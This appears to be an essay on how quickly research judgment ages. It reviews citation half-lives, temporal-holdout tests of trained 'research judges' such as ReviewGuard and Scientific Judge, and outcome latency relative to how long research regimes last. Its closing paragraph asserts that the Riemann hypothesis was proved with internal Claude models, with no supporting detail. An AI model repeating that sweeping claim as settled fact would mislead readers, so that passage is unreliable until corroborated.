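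In *Attention decay in science*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015) followed papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics up to 2010, concentrating on the most cited 10%. A paper's yearly citations usually peaked two to seven years after publication. They defined its half-life by the last year in which it received at least half as many citations as in its peak year. This half-life shortened over the decades in all four fields. When they measured it instead by the number of papers the field had published since the peak, it was roughly constant, with slight rises in medicine and biology.

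This pattern follows from T = H/v when H is constant and v is the number of papers per year. It is the strongest evidence in the citation literature that work in a field ages with the number of papers published rather than with calendar time.

The result depends on the definition, though. When Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues used the first year in which citations dropped below half the peak, the half-life in years stayed about the same and the half-life in papers rose. By that measure, attention fades with time elapsed rather than with the number of papers published. The original definition may also make older papers' half-lives look longer, because a paper that peaked in 1980 had thirty years to attract a late burst of citations before the data ended, while one that peaked in 2000 had only ten. Fitted decay rates, which don't rely on either cut-off, did increase over time, but the recent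 papers again had shorter records.

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, report the opposite trend. For papers published before 2006, they measured each paper's share of its field's citations over its first ten years. The time this share took to halve after its peak increased in every discipline they studied. Lists of the 50 most cited papers also came to change less from year to year. In their simulation, simulated authors discover some papers at random and otherwise favour those already highly cited. Under these rules, exponential growth in output is enough to keep established papers among the most cited. If AI multiplies the number of papers, researchers might therefore stay with familiar methods for longer, even when better ones exist.

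### Figures since 2023

Neither of the broad studies goes past 2023, and newer figures cover narrower areas. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports figures for three topics in language-model research. Papers from 2025 on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, had a mean reference age of 3.6 years, compared with 3.8 years for papers on using language models as judges and 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics. All three are lower than the 6.2 years for language processing in 2022, but the first two topics are so new that there is little old work on them to cite.

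The simple exponential model fits these reference lists poorly. In the reward-model papers, 62% of references were less than two years old, while an exponential distribution with the same mean would have about 43% in that range. The papers cite many very recent papers and a few much older ones.

Successful papers have also been collecting citations faster. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the top fifth of papers took about 1,100 days to reach 100 citations in 2010 and about 800 in 2019. Growth alone would shorten this time too, because papers reach 100 citations sooner when more people are writing papers.

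Since then, AI has started to influence reference lists directly. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that language models choose older works to cite than human authors do, even when the comparison covers only works from before 2024, which the models' training data would have included. The difference was largest for citations that contrast a paper with earlier work, at 2.6 years for the OpenAI model GPT-5.1. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) compares groups of authors by signs of AI use in their writing. The share of references that were at most seven years old differed between the groups by 2.0 percentage points before 2023 and by 6.4 points in 2025–2026, so some of the difference predates the tools. Reference ages from 2026 partly reflect how models pick citations, and they could rise even while research speeds up.

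### What reference ages imply about heuristics

A short reference age shows how quickly a reader falls behind. In 2022 the median reference was three years old in language processing and four in the other AI categories. A researcher, or a model trained to judge research, whose knowledge stopped four years earlier would have missed about half or more of the works in a typical reference list. That would make it much harder to decide whether an idea is new or which existing methods it has to beat.

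The mean reference age also limits how fast a paper's chance of being cited can decline. In a growing literature, the rate of decline, d, cannot exceed 1 divided by that mean. With a mean of 6.7 years, the half-life is at least 4.7 years, and it is longer if growth partly explains why the references are so young. Reference ages therefore give only a minimum lifetime, though people who cite falling ages as a sign of rapid expiry treat them as the lifetime itself.

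Even an exact value of d would describe only papers, and a heuristic can outlast many of them. If training larger networks on more data keeps working, each new paper will cite the latest large network and drop the previous one, so references will stay recent even though the advice hasn't changed. Authors may also stop citing an idea because everyone accepts it. Davis and Cochran trace this observation to the sociologist Robert Merton, and later writers called it "obliteration by incorporation".

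Sometimes new references do reflect a new heuristic. Nguyen and Eger give the example of automatic metrics for judging machine-written text. Researchers relied for many years on metrics from the early 2000s, then quickly replaced them with much better ones in the late 2010s. Anyone who had learned to choose between methods using the old scores had to relearn. A heuristic can also start working long after the paper behind it appears. Wahle and colleagues mention the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997 that became prominent only later, once computers were powerful enough. Researchers who adopted it then were following new advice, even though the paper they cited was old.

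## Testing whether a trained judge of research gets worse with time

Citation ages show how much new work a researcher or model has missed, but not how much worse their predictions have become. Researchers can measure that directly with a temporal holdout, which tests a trained judge on research from after its training period. Such judges matter in practice because models fine-tuned (trained further) on past outcomes get the best results in comparing research ideas, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

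Existing tests extend only about a year ahead. Learned judges stay useful over that time, though some lose accuracy. Most of the tests also changed something besides the date, which makes it hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from ageing.

### How a temporal holdout works

For a judge that predicts citations, the full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date, such as the end of 2023.
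2. Train the judge only on papers that were public by then.
3. Count only the citations that those papers had received by then.
4. Start from a base model whose pretraining data (the general text it learned from first) also end by then, and restrict any search tool to the same period.
5. Test the judge on papers that first appeared afterwards, and give each paper the same length of time to collect citations.
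6. Test a second judge, trained up to the later period, on the same papers.

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe much of this procedure and explain why their own test falls short of it. They trained a model to predict the citations of AI papers. They write that a strict test would require retraining the model with cutoffs for papers and citation labels fixed in advance, then evaluating it on papers first made public after those cutoffs, over a fixed citation period. Their training papers run through 2025, and they counted citations in December 2025.

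The training cutoff should apply to the labels as well as the papers. Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2023. If a 2022 paper's citations are counted in 2025, many of them will reflect what interested researchers in 2024 and 2025, so a judge trained on that count learns something about the period it is supposed to predict.

Pretraining can leak information too. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found that how well language models remember a paper correlates with its citations. For most models, the correlation was stronger for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the training data ended, than for papers from 2023. A model may therefore have picked up early discussion of a paper before it was cited much.

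The sixth step is necessary because some years are harder to predict than others. Suppose a judge trained on papers up to 2023 scores 80% on other papers from 2023 and 72% on papers from 2025. If a judge retrained on papers up to 2025 scores only 75% on the same 2025 papers, the greater difficulty of those papers accounts for five of the eight lost points, and ageing accounts for three.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, made this comparison for general language models. They trained a separate small model on web text from each year and calculated

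$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the prediction error on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$. The excess error grew steadily with the gap between the years, and it was larger when models predicted later text than when they predicted earlier text.

*Drift Happens* (2026) averages over many cutoffs instead, so that no single hard period dominates. If $M_{i,j}$ is the score on period $j$ of a model trained up to period $i$, the average score $\ell$ periods after training is

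$$F(\ell) = \operatorname{mean}_i M_{i,i+\ell}.$$

When six models sorted arXiv papers into subject areas, their performance fell by only 2.5–2.9% over time. The ability to recognise a paper's subject seems to decline slowly, but a judge of research also has to predict which subjects will soon matter.

Without such a correction, a change in a model's score over time means little. Thomas and colleagues asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to predict what papers from 2012 to 2025 cited, and scores were lower for later papers. On questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, the same models scored higher for later articles. Neither trend shows that the models' knowledge had expired, since most of this material probably predates the end of their training data. Scores do not always vary much by year, however. In *SciImpact* (2026), models that saw only titles and abstracts, with no dates,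 predicted citations about equally well for papers from four five-year periods between 2001 and 2020.

People who already use a judge can also watch its recent scores for early signs that it is getting worse. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues predicted the next year's score from either the latest year's score alone or the average of all earlier years. Using the latest score gave about a third less error than using the average.

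### Falling scores in ReviewGuard

ReviewGuard predicts citations less well for later papers, which looks like ageing. Rasool and colleagues trained it on reviews of AI conference papers and then on the citation counts of accepted papers. They tested it on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and later appeared elsewhere. The table gives the rank correlation between its predicted ratings and the papers' later citations, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

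| Test papers | Number | ReviewGuard | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all years | 473 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 2023 | 412 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 2024–2025 | 355 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 2025 only | 115 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Rasool and colleagues would expect later years to be harder if topics drift. But the human reviewers' correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.41, about as much as the model's and proportionally more (20% against 15%). The reviewers scored each paper at submission, so their judgment was up to date. Their decline probably means citations were harder to predict for recent papers, which had little time to collect any. The reviewers are a rough substitute for the retrained judge in step six, and by that comparison ReviewGuard shows no clear ageing.

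The starting correlation of 0.79 is also doubtful. It comes from a random fifth of the 2,365 papers, which should give a value close to the 0.61 that Rasool and colleagues report for all of them. Their result for the thousand most-cited papers is 0.78, so the random sample may have come from that group.

### Scientific Judge on papers from 2025

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment comparing eight judges trained on the same data. The team paired arXiv papers by subject and publication date and labelled the paper in each pair with clearly more citations as the better one, producing 720,341 training pairs from papers published through 2024. They then trained what they call Scientific Judge by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning, picks a paper and receives a reward if it is right.

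They tested it on 1,000 other pairs from the same years as the training papers and on 904 pairs from 2025. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the papers swapped the second time, and got credit only if it picked the correct paper both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%.

The base models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and Meta's Llama family. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

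| Base model | Released | Judge's accuracy, papers through 2024 | Judge's accuracy, 2025 papers | Change in judge | Change in untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | July 2025 | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | 77.3% | 80.9% | +3.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 81.5% | 73.9% | −7.6 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 79.9% | 72.5% | −7.4 | −2.1 |
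| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 76.6% | 68.8% | −7.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | September 2024 | 72.8% | 65.9% | −6.9 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 61.9% | 66.3% | +4.4 | +18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 57.9% | 58.7% | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Training still helped on the 2025 papers, adding 11 to 43 points depending on the model. Some of the gain in the smallest models came simply from answering consistently. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.3% on the earlier papers, far below random guessing, which suggests that it usually chose a paper by its position in the pair.

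The four larger Qwen2.5 judges each lost about seven or eight points. That is too much to attribute to chance, since the margin of error on the largest judge's drop is about four points. The two Qwen3 judges lost nothing. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge and the Llama judge also held up, although their base models are at least as old as the others.

Tong and colleagues did not build the two test sets in the same way, and the differences affect the scores in opposite directions:

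- In the earlier set, the better paper led by at least 32 citations in every field. In the 2025 set the minimum was 32 in computer science and physics but only 12 in mathematics and the remaining fields, where some pairs may therefore be closer.
- Tong and colleagues took the 2025 citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. A lead of 32 citations is much more impressive after a year than after ten, so the computer science and physics pairs may be easier than the earlier ones. They also measure early attention, not lasting influence.
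- The earlier set covers many publication years, so its score is an average over them. A drop in 2025 could be part of a difference between old and recent papers that already existed before the cutoff.

The training labels may also have helped all eight judges. Tong and colleagues collected papers through 7 December 2025 before selecting those from 2024 and earlier for training, and they give no earlier cutoff for the citation counts. If the counts date from about then, they include citations made during 2025. For two papers from December 2024, nearly all of the required eight-citation lead would come from 2025. The judges would then have learned partly from what researchers valued in the test year, and the results would understate how fast a trained judge gets worse.

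Tong and colleagues conclude that the judges learned signals of value that last beyond the training period. They don't discuss two other possible explanations for the differences between judges. Judgment may go out of date sooner in fast-moving fields, and a newer base model may bring a judge up to date without new outcome labels.

### Computer science compared with physics

The largest Qwen2.5 judge lost 12 points in computer science and less than two in physics, which seems at first to support the idea that judgment goes out of date sooner in faster fields.

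| Field | Judge, papers through 2024 | Judge, 2025 papers | Gain from training, papers through 2024 | Gain from training, 2025 papers | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 82.7% | 70.7% | 20.2 | 14.7 | 75,530 |
| Mathematics | 86.8% | 73.1% | 13.2 | 5.8 | 32,182 |
| Physics | 79.4% | 77.7% | 19.1 | 11.7 | 598,426 |
| Other fields | 78.4% | 73.5% | 18.3 | 23.5 | 14,203 |

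Mathematics doesn't fit, because the judge lost even more there, 13.7 points, although mathematics is a slow field by citation age, at least going by Nguyen and Eger's figures for partial differential equations. The lower citation threshold may have made the mathematics pairs harder, and there were only 104 of them, so the result is weak evidence against the idea. But if a different threshold can cause a drop this large, the drop in computer science may not come from the field's pace either.

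The comparison with the untrained model is a bigger problem for the idea that the judge's training expired faster in computer science. Before any training on citations, Qwen2.5-32B already did 6.5 points worse on the 2025 computer science papers than on the earlier ones, and 5.7 points better in physics. This gap of about 12 points is slightly larger than the corresponding gap for the trained judge. The judge's gain from training on citation pairs shrank by 5.5 points in computer science and 7.4 in physics. The gain held up better in computer science for five of the eight base models and in physics for the other three.

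Subtracting the untrained score may remove some real ageing, because a base model's knowledge of a field also goes out of date. Qwen3-30B provides a check because it came out in mid-2025, so its knowledge should have been fairly current. Without training on citations, it improved by 8.3 points in physics and 0.6 in computer science. Most of the difference between the fields therefore appears even in a recent model, probably because the 2025 physics pairs were easier. Perhaps four or five points could still come from faster ageing in computer science, but that is within the margin of error for 300 pairs per field.

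Physics also had nearly eight times as many training pairs as computer science, which could make a judge more reliable there regardless of how fast either field moves. These results therefore don't establish that judgment expires sooner in faster fields, but one year and four broad subject groups are too weak a test to rule it out.

### Newer base models trained on the same labels

The evidence that a newer base model helps is stronger. The judge based on Qwen3-4B scored 4.2 points lower than the one based on Qwen2.5-32B on the earlier papers, but 7.0 points higher on the 2025 papers. If Qwen3-4B were simply a better model, its judge should have scored higher on both sets. The labels can't explain the reversal, since both judges were trained on the same pairs.

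The models already showed nearly all of the reversal before training. Between the earlier and the later test set, untrained Qwen3-4B improved by 6.6 points and untrained Qwen2.5-32B got worse by 4.2. The gain from citation training shrank by similar amounts for both models, 3.0 and 3.4 points. So what the judges learned from labels may have become slightly less useful for both models, and the newer model's general knowledge may have made up for the loss.

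Qwen3 might have had an unfair advantage, because some of the test papers appeared before its release and could have been in its training data. Tong and colleagues checked this by comparing papers from January to July 2025 with papers from September to December, after both Qwen3 models were out. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% for the larger judge and from 80.9% to 80.4% for the smaller one, so exposure to the test papers in training explains little of the advantage. But the later group had only 194 pairs, so the comparison could have missed a real drop of several points.

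The test papers also appeared between 3 and 15 months after the release of Qwen2.5, but at most 5 months after that of Qwen3. A judge based on Qwen3 may lose accuracy in the same way once Qwen3 is a year old. Only a test on papers from the second half of 2026 or later would show whether Qwen3 stays accurate for longer or was just tested too soon for a decline to appear.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are harder to explain. Llama is the oldest base model, yet its judge scored about the same on both sets. The judges built on these two models were the weakest on the earlier papers, so they may rely on general signs of a strong paper, which stay useful for longer, and have little specific knowledge that could go out of date. Tong and colleagues' results aren't enough to confirm this.

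If the effect of a newer base model is real, a developer could partly update a judge by training a recent model on old outcomes. This weakens the premise that relearning taste takes fresh outcomes, at least if "outcomes" means labelled examples. But a newer base model was also trained on newer papers, which describe what worked and what other researchers took up. It still learns about recent outcomes from this text, so somebody must first produce and publish them.

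### Predicting experimental results instead of citations

Tests based on citations have to wait for citations to accumulate. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by asking which of two ideas performed better on a set of benchmarks. Each pair's result comes from the paper that compared the two ideas, so it is as complete for a recent pair as for an old one.

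They trained the judge on 6,000 earlier pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also limited the judge's literature search to papers from before that date. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%.

This shows that a judge can apply what it learns from past experiments to later ones. It doesn't show how much accuracy the judge lost over time, because Wen and colleagues give no score for pairs held out from the earlier period. If the judge would have scored 77% on those pairs too, it lost nothing, but if it would have scored 85%, it lost eight points within about a year.

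A judge could do well by always picking the newer idea, since papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, and this shortcut would never go out of date. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that the judge was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. They also tested it on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, and it was right 63.6% of the time. Unpublished results can't have leaked into training, but the estimate is rough because the sample is so small.

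Fine-tuning on the same 6,000 pairs helped GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ends in September 2021, much less, raising its accuracy from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from both stronger reasoning and newer knowledge of AI research. The result fits Scientific Judge, where old labels helped more when the base model was recent. It is weaker evidence than the reversal between Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B, because GPT-3.5 is also less capable than GPT-4.1 in general.

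Human experts who were up to date still did worse than the learned judge. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers, most of whom had published on the topic they were judging, and gave each of 45 difficult pairs to five of them. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, and the learned judge was right for 29.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, report a much larger fall on later work. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks. It scored 77.1% on test pairs from the same mix of years as the training pairs, but 45.7% on 705 pairs from 2024 onwards. The best of several other trained versions scored 49.1% on those later pairs. Random guessing would score 25%, because their scoring rule also requires the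 right answer in both orders.

The later pairs came from outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Mule and colleagues also included every possible pair, however close the results, whereas they had sorted the original pairs by the size of the gap. GPT-5, which they did not train on any of the pairs, fell from 61.1% to 46.0%, about half of the trained judge's 31-point drop, even though it had no leaderboard training to go out of date. The other half could come from the change of subject, age, or both.

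A third test suggests that age wasn't the main problem. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, which cover language processing, vision, robotics and general machine learning after June 2024, the same judge scored 63.4% and the best version 67.5%. That is well above its accuracy on the 705 pairs, even though most of the ideas are about as recent. It doesn't prove that the judge can assess ideas newer than those it was trained on, because Mule and colleagues collected their leaderboards shortly before the website closed, so some training ideas may be just as new.

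### Forecasting awards from frozen evidence

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits what a model can look up to a collection of files from before a cutoff, usually January 2025, with no internet access. The model then predicts outcomes that are scored in November 2025, such as which papers will collect the most citations and which award level a conference paper will reach.

For awards, they also asked the models about papers from before the cutoff. Accuracy should have been higher on these older papers if the models had memorised old awards or if their judgment had become outdated. Of eleven models, seven did better on the newer papers, three did worse and one did equally well on both. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 3.5% on the older papers to 28.7% on the newer ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 47.2% to 29.5%.

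Changes this large in both directions are unlikely to reflect judgment improving or decaying. Picking one of the four award levels at random would be right about a quarter of the time, yet six models scored below 10% on the older papers. Something other than research taste must have lowered their scores, such as a tendency to choose a level that was rare among those papers. Ye and colleagues also warn that the two groups may differ in difficulty. Their method of freezing the evidence is useful for a strict holdout, but the award scores provide almost no evidence about how fast judgment gets worse.

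### Whether scientists' own judgments drift

Some developers train judges on scientists' ratings of ideas instead of on citations or experiments. If scientists change their minds within weeks, such a judge would be out of date almost as soon as training ended. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, argue that ratings change over time, but random variation explains their data at least as well.

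Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas on each of two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. Six of the ideas each time came from an AI system. The seventh was the same human-written idea on both occasions, and the participants didn't know it would return. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and separate ratings on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

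The two overall scores for the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement). The second score was 0.44 points higher on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With 63 people, random changes of that size would typically shift the average by about 0.28 points, so a shift of 0.44 is not unusual.

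If opinions drift, people who wait longer between ratings should change their scores more, but if ratings are just noisy, the length of the wait shouldn't matter. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of the time gap. They also calculated that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the opinion had changed.

The importance researchers gave each criterion didn't change significantly either. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that scientists keep stable priorities while their general leniency shifts. Stable priorities are plausible, but three weeks is a short time for a field's values to change, and the data don't establish that leniency shifted.

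Zhang and colleagues also tuned a model to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned that gain into a loss of 0.16 points (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain was temporary. However, the correction relies on one noisy rating per person on each occasion, and the interval includes improvements larger than 0.29. Nearly half of the ideas were also the same in both rounds, which limited how much the scores could improve.

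Noise in the ratings also limits how well a learned judge can match them. With a reliability of 0.59, even a model that predicted each scientist's settled opinion exactly would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.59}$, or 0.77, with a single rating. Collecting several ratings of each idea would reduce the noise, but drift would require new ratings as time passes. Researchers could find out which problem they have by asking the same people to rate the same ideas again after a few days and after a year. If agreement with the first ratings is no worse after a year than after a few days, the old ratings are still good to train on.

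## Estimating how long it takes to learn whether a direction paid off

Anyone updating a learned judge or their own research taste has to use outcomes that have already arrived. The delay hardly matters when outcomes take a few days, but when they take several years, the field may have changed since researchers chose the direction, in which case the outcomes show what used to work.

### Waiting times for different outcomes

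A direction can pay off in several senses, and some take far longer to establish than others. In the table below, the times for training runs come from Alan Chan and colleagues. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) gives the range used for citations, which is based on papers in two biomedical journals. The times for replication, adoption and recognition are rough estimates. The second-to-last column divides each time by a regime length of two years, and the last column divides it by ten weeks, which is roughly how long that regime would last at ten times the pace.

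| Outcome | Typical time | Ratio, two-year regime | Ratio, ten-week regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer checks a proof | Hours to days | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 |
| A small training run finishes | About a day | Below 0.01 | About 0.01 |
| A method works at full scale | Three months or more | 0.13 or more | 1.3 or more |
| Others replicate the result | Six months to two years | 0.25–1 | 2.5–10 |
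| Others adopt it | One to three years | 0.5–1.5 | 5–15 |
| Citations show its influence | 2.4 to 4 years | 1.2–2 | 12–20 |
| The field recognises it as important | Ten years or more | 5 or more | 50 or more |

The last column is pessimistic because it keeps the waiting times fixed, and AI shortens some of them. Proof checking has changed the most. In September 2026 a team of AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. By November the job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Older proofs had waited much longer. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but it wasn't formally checked until November 2026. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages.

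Extra computing power lets a laboratory run more small experiments at once. It shortens a full-scale run only if the run stays the same size, and developers have usually used extra hardware to train larger models. AI agents can repeat a computational experiment as soon as someone publishes the code, but they can't make cells grow faster or collect five years of patient data in one year.

Adoption and recognition depend mostly on people and institutions. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that a language model can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, but they expect the profession to change more slowly than AI does because of high costs, restricted access and institutional inertia.

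Speeding up only one part of the wait may achieve little. Suppose an outcome takes six months of research and then six months of peer review. If AI makes the research ten times faster but not the review, the wait falls from 12 months to 6.6. If regimes also shrink from 24 months to 2.4, the ratio of the wait to regime length rises from 0.5 to 2.75.

### What a verdict is worth at each ratio

Let L be the outcome latency, R the expected length of a regime, and r = L/R. If regimes end unpredictably, at a constant average rate, the chance that the regime in which someone chose a direction is still running when the outcome arrives is

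$$P = e^{-r}.$$

With a two-year regime, three cases look like this:

- **r = 0.1.** The outcome takes about ten weeks, and there is a 90% chance that the same heuristics still work when it arrives. A researcher can choose a direction, see the outcome and choose again about ten times in an average regime. The verdict is worth almost as much as in a field that never changes.
- **r = 1.** The outcome takes two years, and the chance is 37%. Conditions have probably changed, so the verdict is a reason to run a quick new test and a poor reason to commit a large budget.
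- **r = 3.** The outcome takes six years, and the chance is 5%. On average the regime has changed three times since the choice. The verdict describes conditions that have almost certainly ended, and it helps only if the lesson happens to carry over.

If every regime lasted exactly two years, the cutoff would be sharper. At r = 1, even a direction chosen on the first day of a regime would not produce its outcome until the last day.

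The weak point of this test is R, because nobody knows how long the present regime will last. An estimate from past regimes will be too long if AI is making regimes shorter. It is safer to calculate r for several values of R and see whether the decision changes.

AI studies already have high ratios. In February 2026, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* described an Oxford University study that found AI often gave wrong health advice. The participants had used three models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and replaced as ChatGPT's main model about 15 months later. If we treat one generation of models as a regime, a study that began when GPT-4o was new and appeared 21 months later would have a ratio of 1.4 (21/15). Another study, led by a Brown University researcher, examined the ethics of using AI for therapy and tested models as old as GPT-3.

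Such a finding may still be true when the ratio is high. The Oxford team traced the wrong advice mostly to how people asked their questions, and people may ask newer models the same way. But somebody has to repeat the study to find out, and the models may have changed again by the time the repeat is published. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

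### Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

In AI research, people try to avoid long waits by testing ideas in small training runs. This works if an idea helps by the same factor at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does, using compute-equivalent gain, written f(C). If the old method needs an amount of computing C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs only C/f(C). When f grows with C, a small run underestimates how much the new method would help at larger sizes.

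Most of the changes they tested had a roughly constant f. These included newer activation functions, optimizers and ways of encoding word order, and most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The main exception was the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the smallest comparison, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. The factor was 29 at a more demanding performance target and about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the switch to an early kind of Transformer alone accounts for a factor of 352.

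The last figure is the least certain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the exact factors are sensitive to how well LSTMs scale. The small runs were also more useful than this comparison suggests, because a gain of 7.9 is large enough to justify a bigger test. Researchers relying on them would have chosen the right direction but badly underestimated how much it mattered. A method that does worse in small runs and better in large ones would be more worrying. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods could exist, but their experiments don't contain one.

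It took two years and much larger training runs to show that a 2020 heuristic based on small runs was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had estimated how developers should divide a growing computing budget between larger models and more training data, and their rule favoured larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow equally. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. The two rules work about equally well within the range Kaplan's team tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer rule is 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets.

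More AI researchers might not shorten that kind of wait. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used in training. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Raising A to 200 adds nothing until T passes 100. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Automated researchers could find the better algorithm tomorrow and still wait 20 months to see its benefit.

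The same paper offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' results. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected their budgets to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that help at the scale they already have, and the value of those would become clear sooner.

### How long citations take to settle

Wang, Song and Barabási modelled how citations accumulate, using data from 463,348 physics papers. In their model, well-cited papers attract more citations, every paper gradually loses its novelty, and some papers appeal to other researchers more than others do. After t days, a paper has

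$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right)$$

citations, where m is 30 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The parameter λ sets the eventual total, μ sets how soon the citations come, and σ sets how widely they spread over time.

For one physics paper, the best fit was λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. The predicted lifetime total is m(e^λ − 1), or about 499 citations, and the "impact time" is e^μ days, or 4.4 years. The predicted count at that time is only 96 citations, less than a fifth of the total, and it takes about 11 years to reach half. Impact times like those in the table therefore come early in the life of a highly cited paper.

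We don't always have to wait for a paper's full citation count. Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations for papers from the 1960s and predicted a range for each paper's count 30 years after publication. The true count fell within that range for 93.5% of the papers. But five years is still 2.5 times as long as a two-year regime. The method is also weakest for the papers that matter most, because the correlation between early and long-term citations, which holds for most papers, breaks down among those with the most citations in the long run. The model also can't predict a late revival, such as the surge of interest in Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks four decades after they published it.

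### Delayed recognition

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how common such revivals are among 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, $c_0$, to its citations in its best year, $c_{t_m}$. They then add up how far the paper fell below the line in each year before the peak:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}},$$

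where $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year t and $c_t$ is the number of citations that year. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years has B = 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next has B = 90.

The study found no boundary between ordinary papers and late successes. B, its measure of delayed recognition, varies continuously over several orders of magnitude, and many papers became highly influential more than 50 years after publication. In one extreme case, a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson went largely unnoticed for more than a century. Most papers have low values, however, and nearly 90% had already passed a peak and declined sharply. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that a paper's chance of revival falls quickly the longer it has gone almost uncited. Treating ten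 years with few citations as failure will therefore usually be correct, but it will misjudge some of the most important papers.

Late successes also tend to come in groups. Ke and colleagues found that revived physics papers on the same topic had very similar citation histories, and Wang and colleagues mention that older papers on superconductivity gained citations after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. That discovery seems to have made a whole direction productive. Labeling those papers "failed" would have been correct until then, so the mistake would lie in keeping the label afterward. The most extreme late successes often became important in a different discipline from their own, where a judge trained on a single field would miss them.

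### Fast verdicts on correctness in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 shows how far apart the fast and slow outcomes can be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

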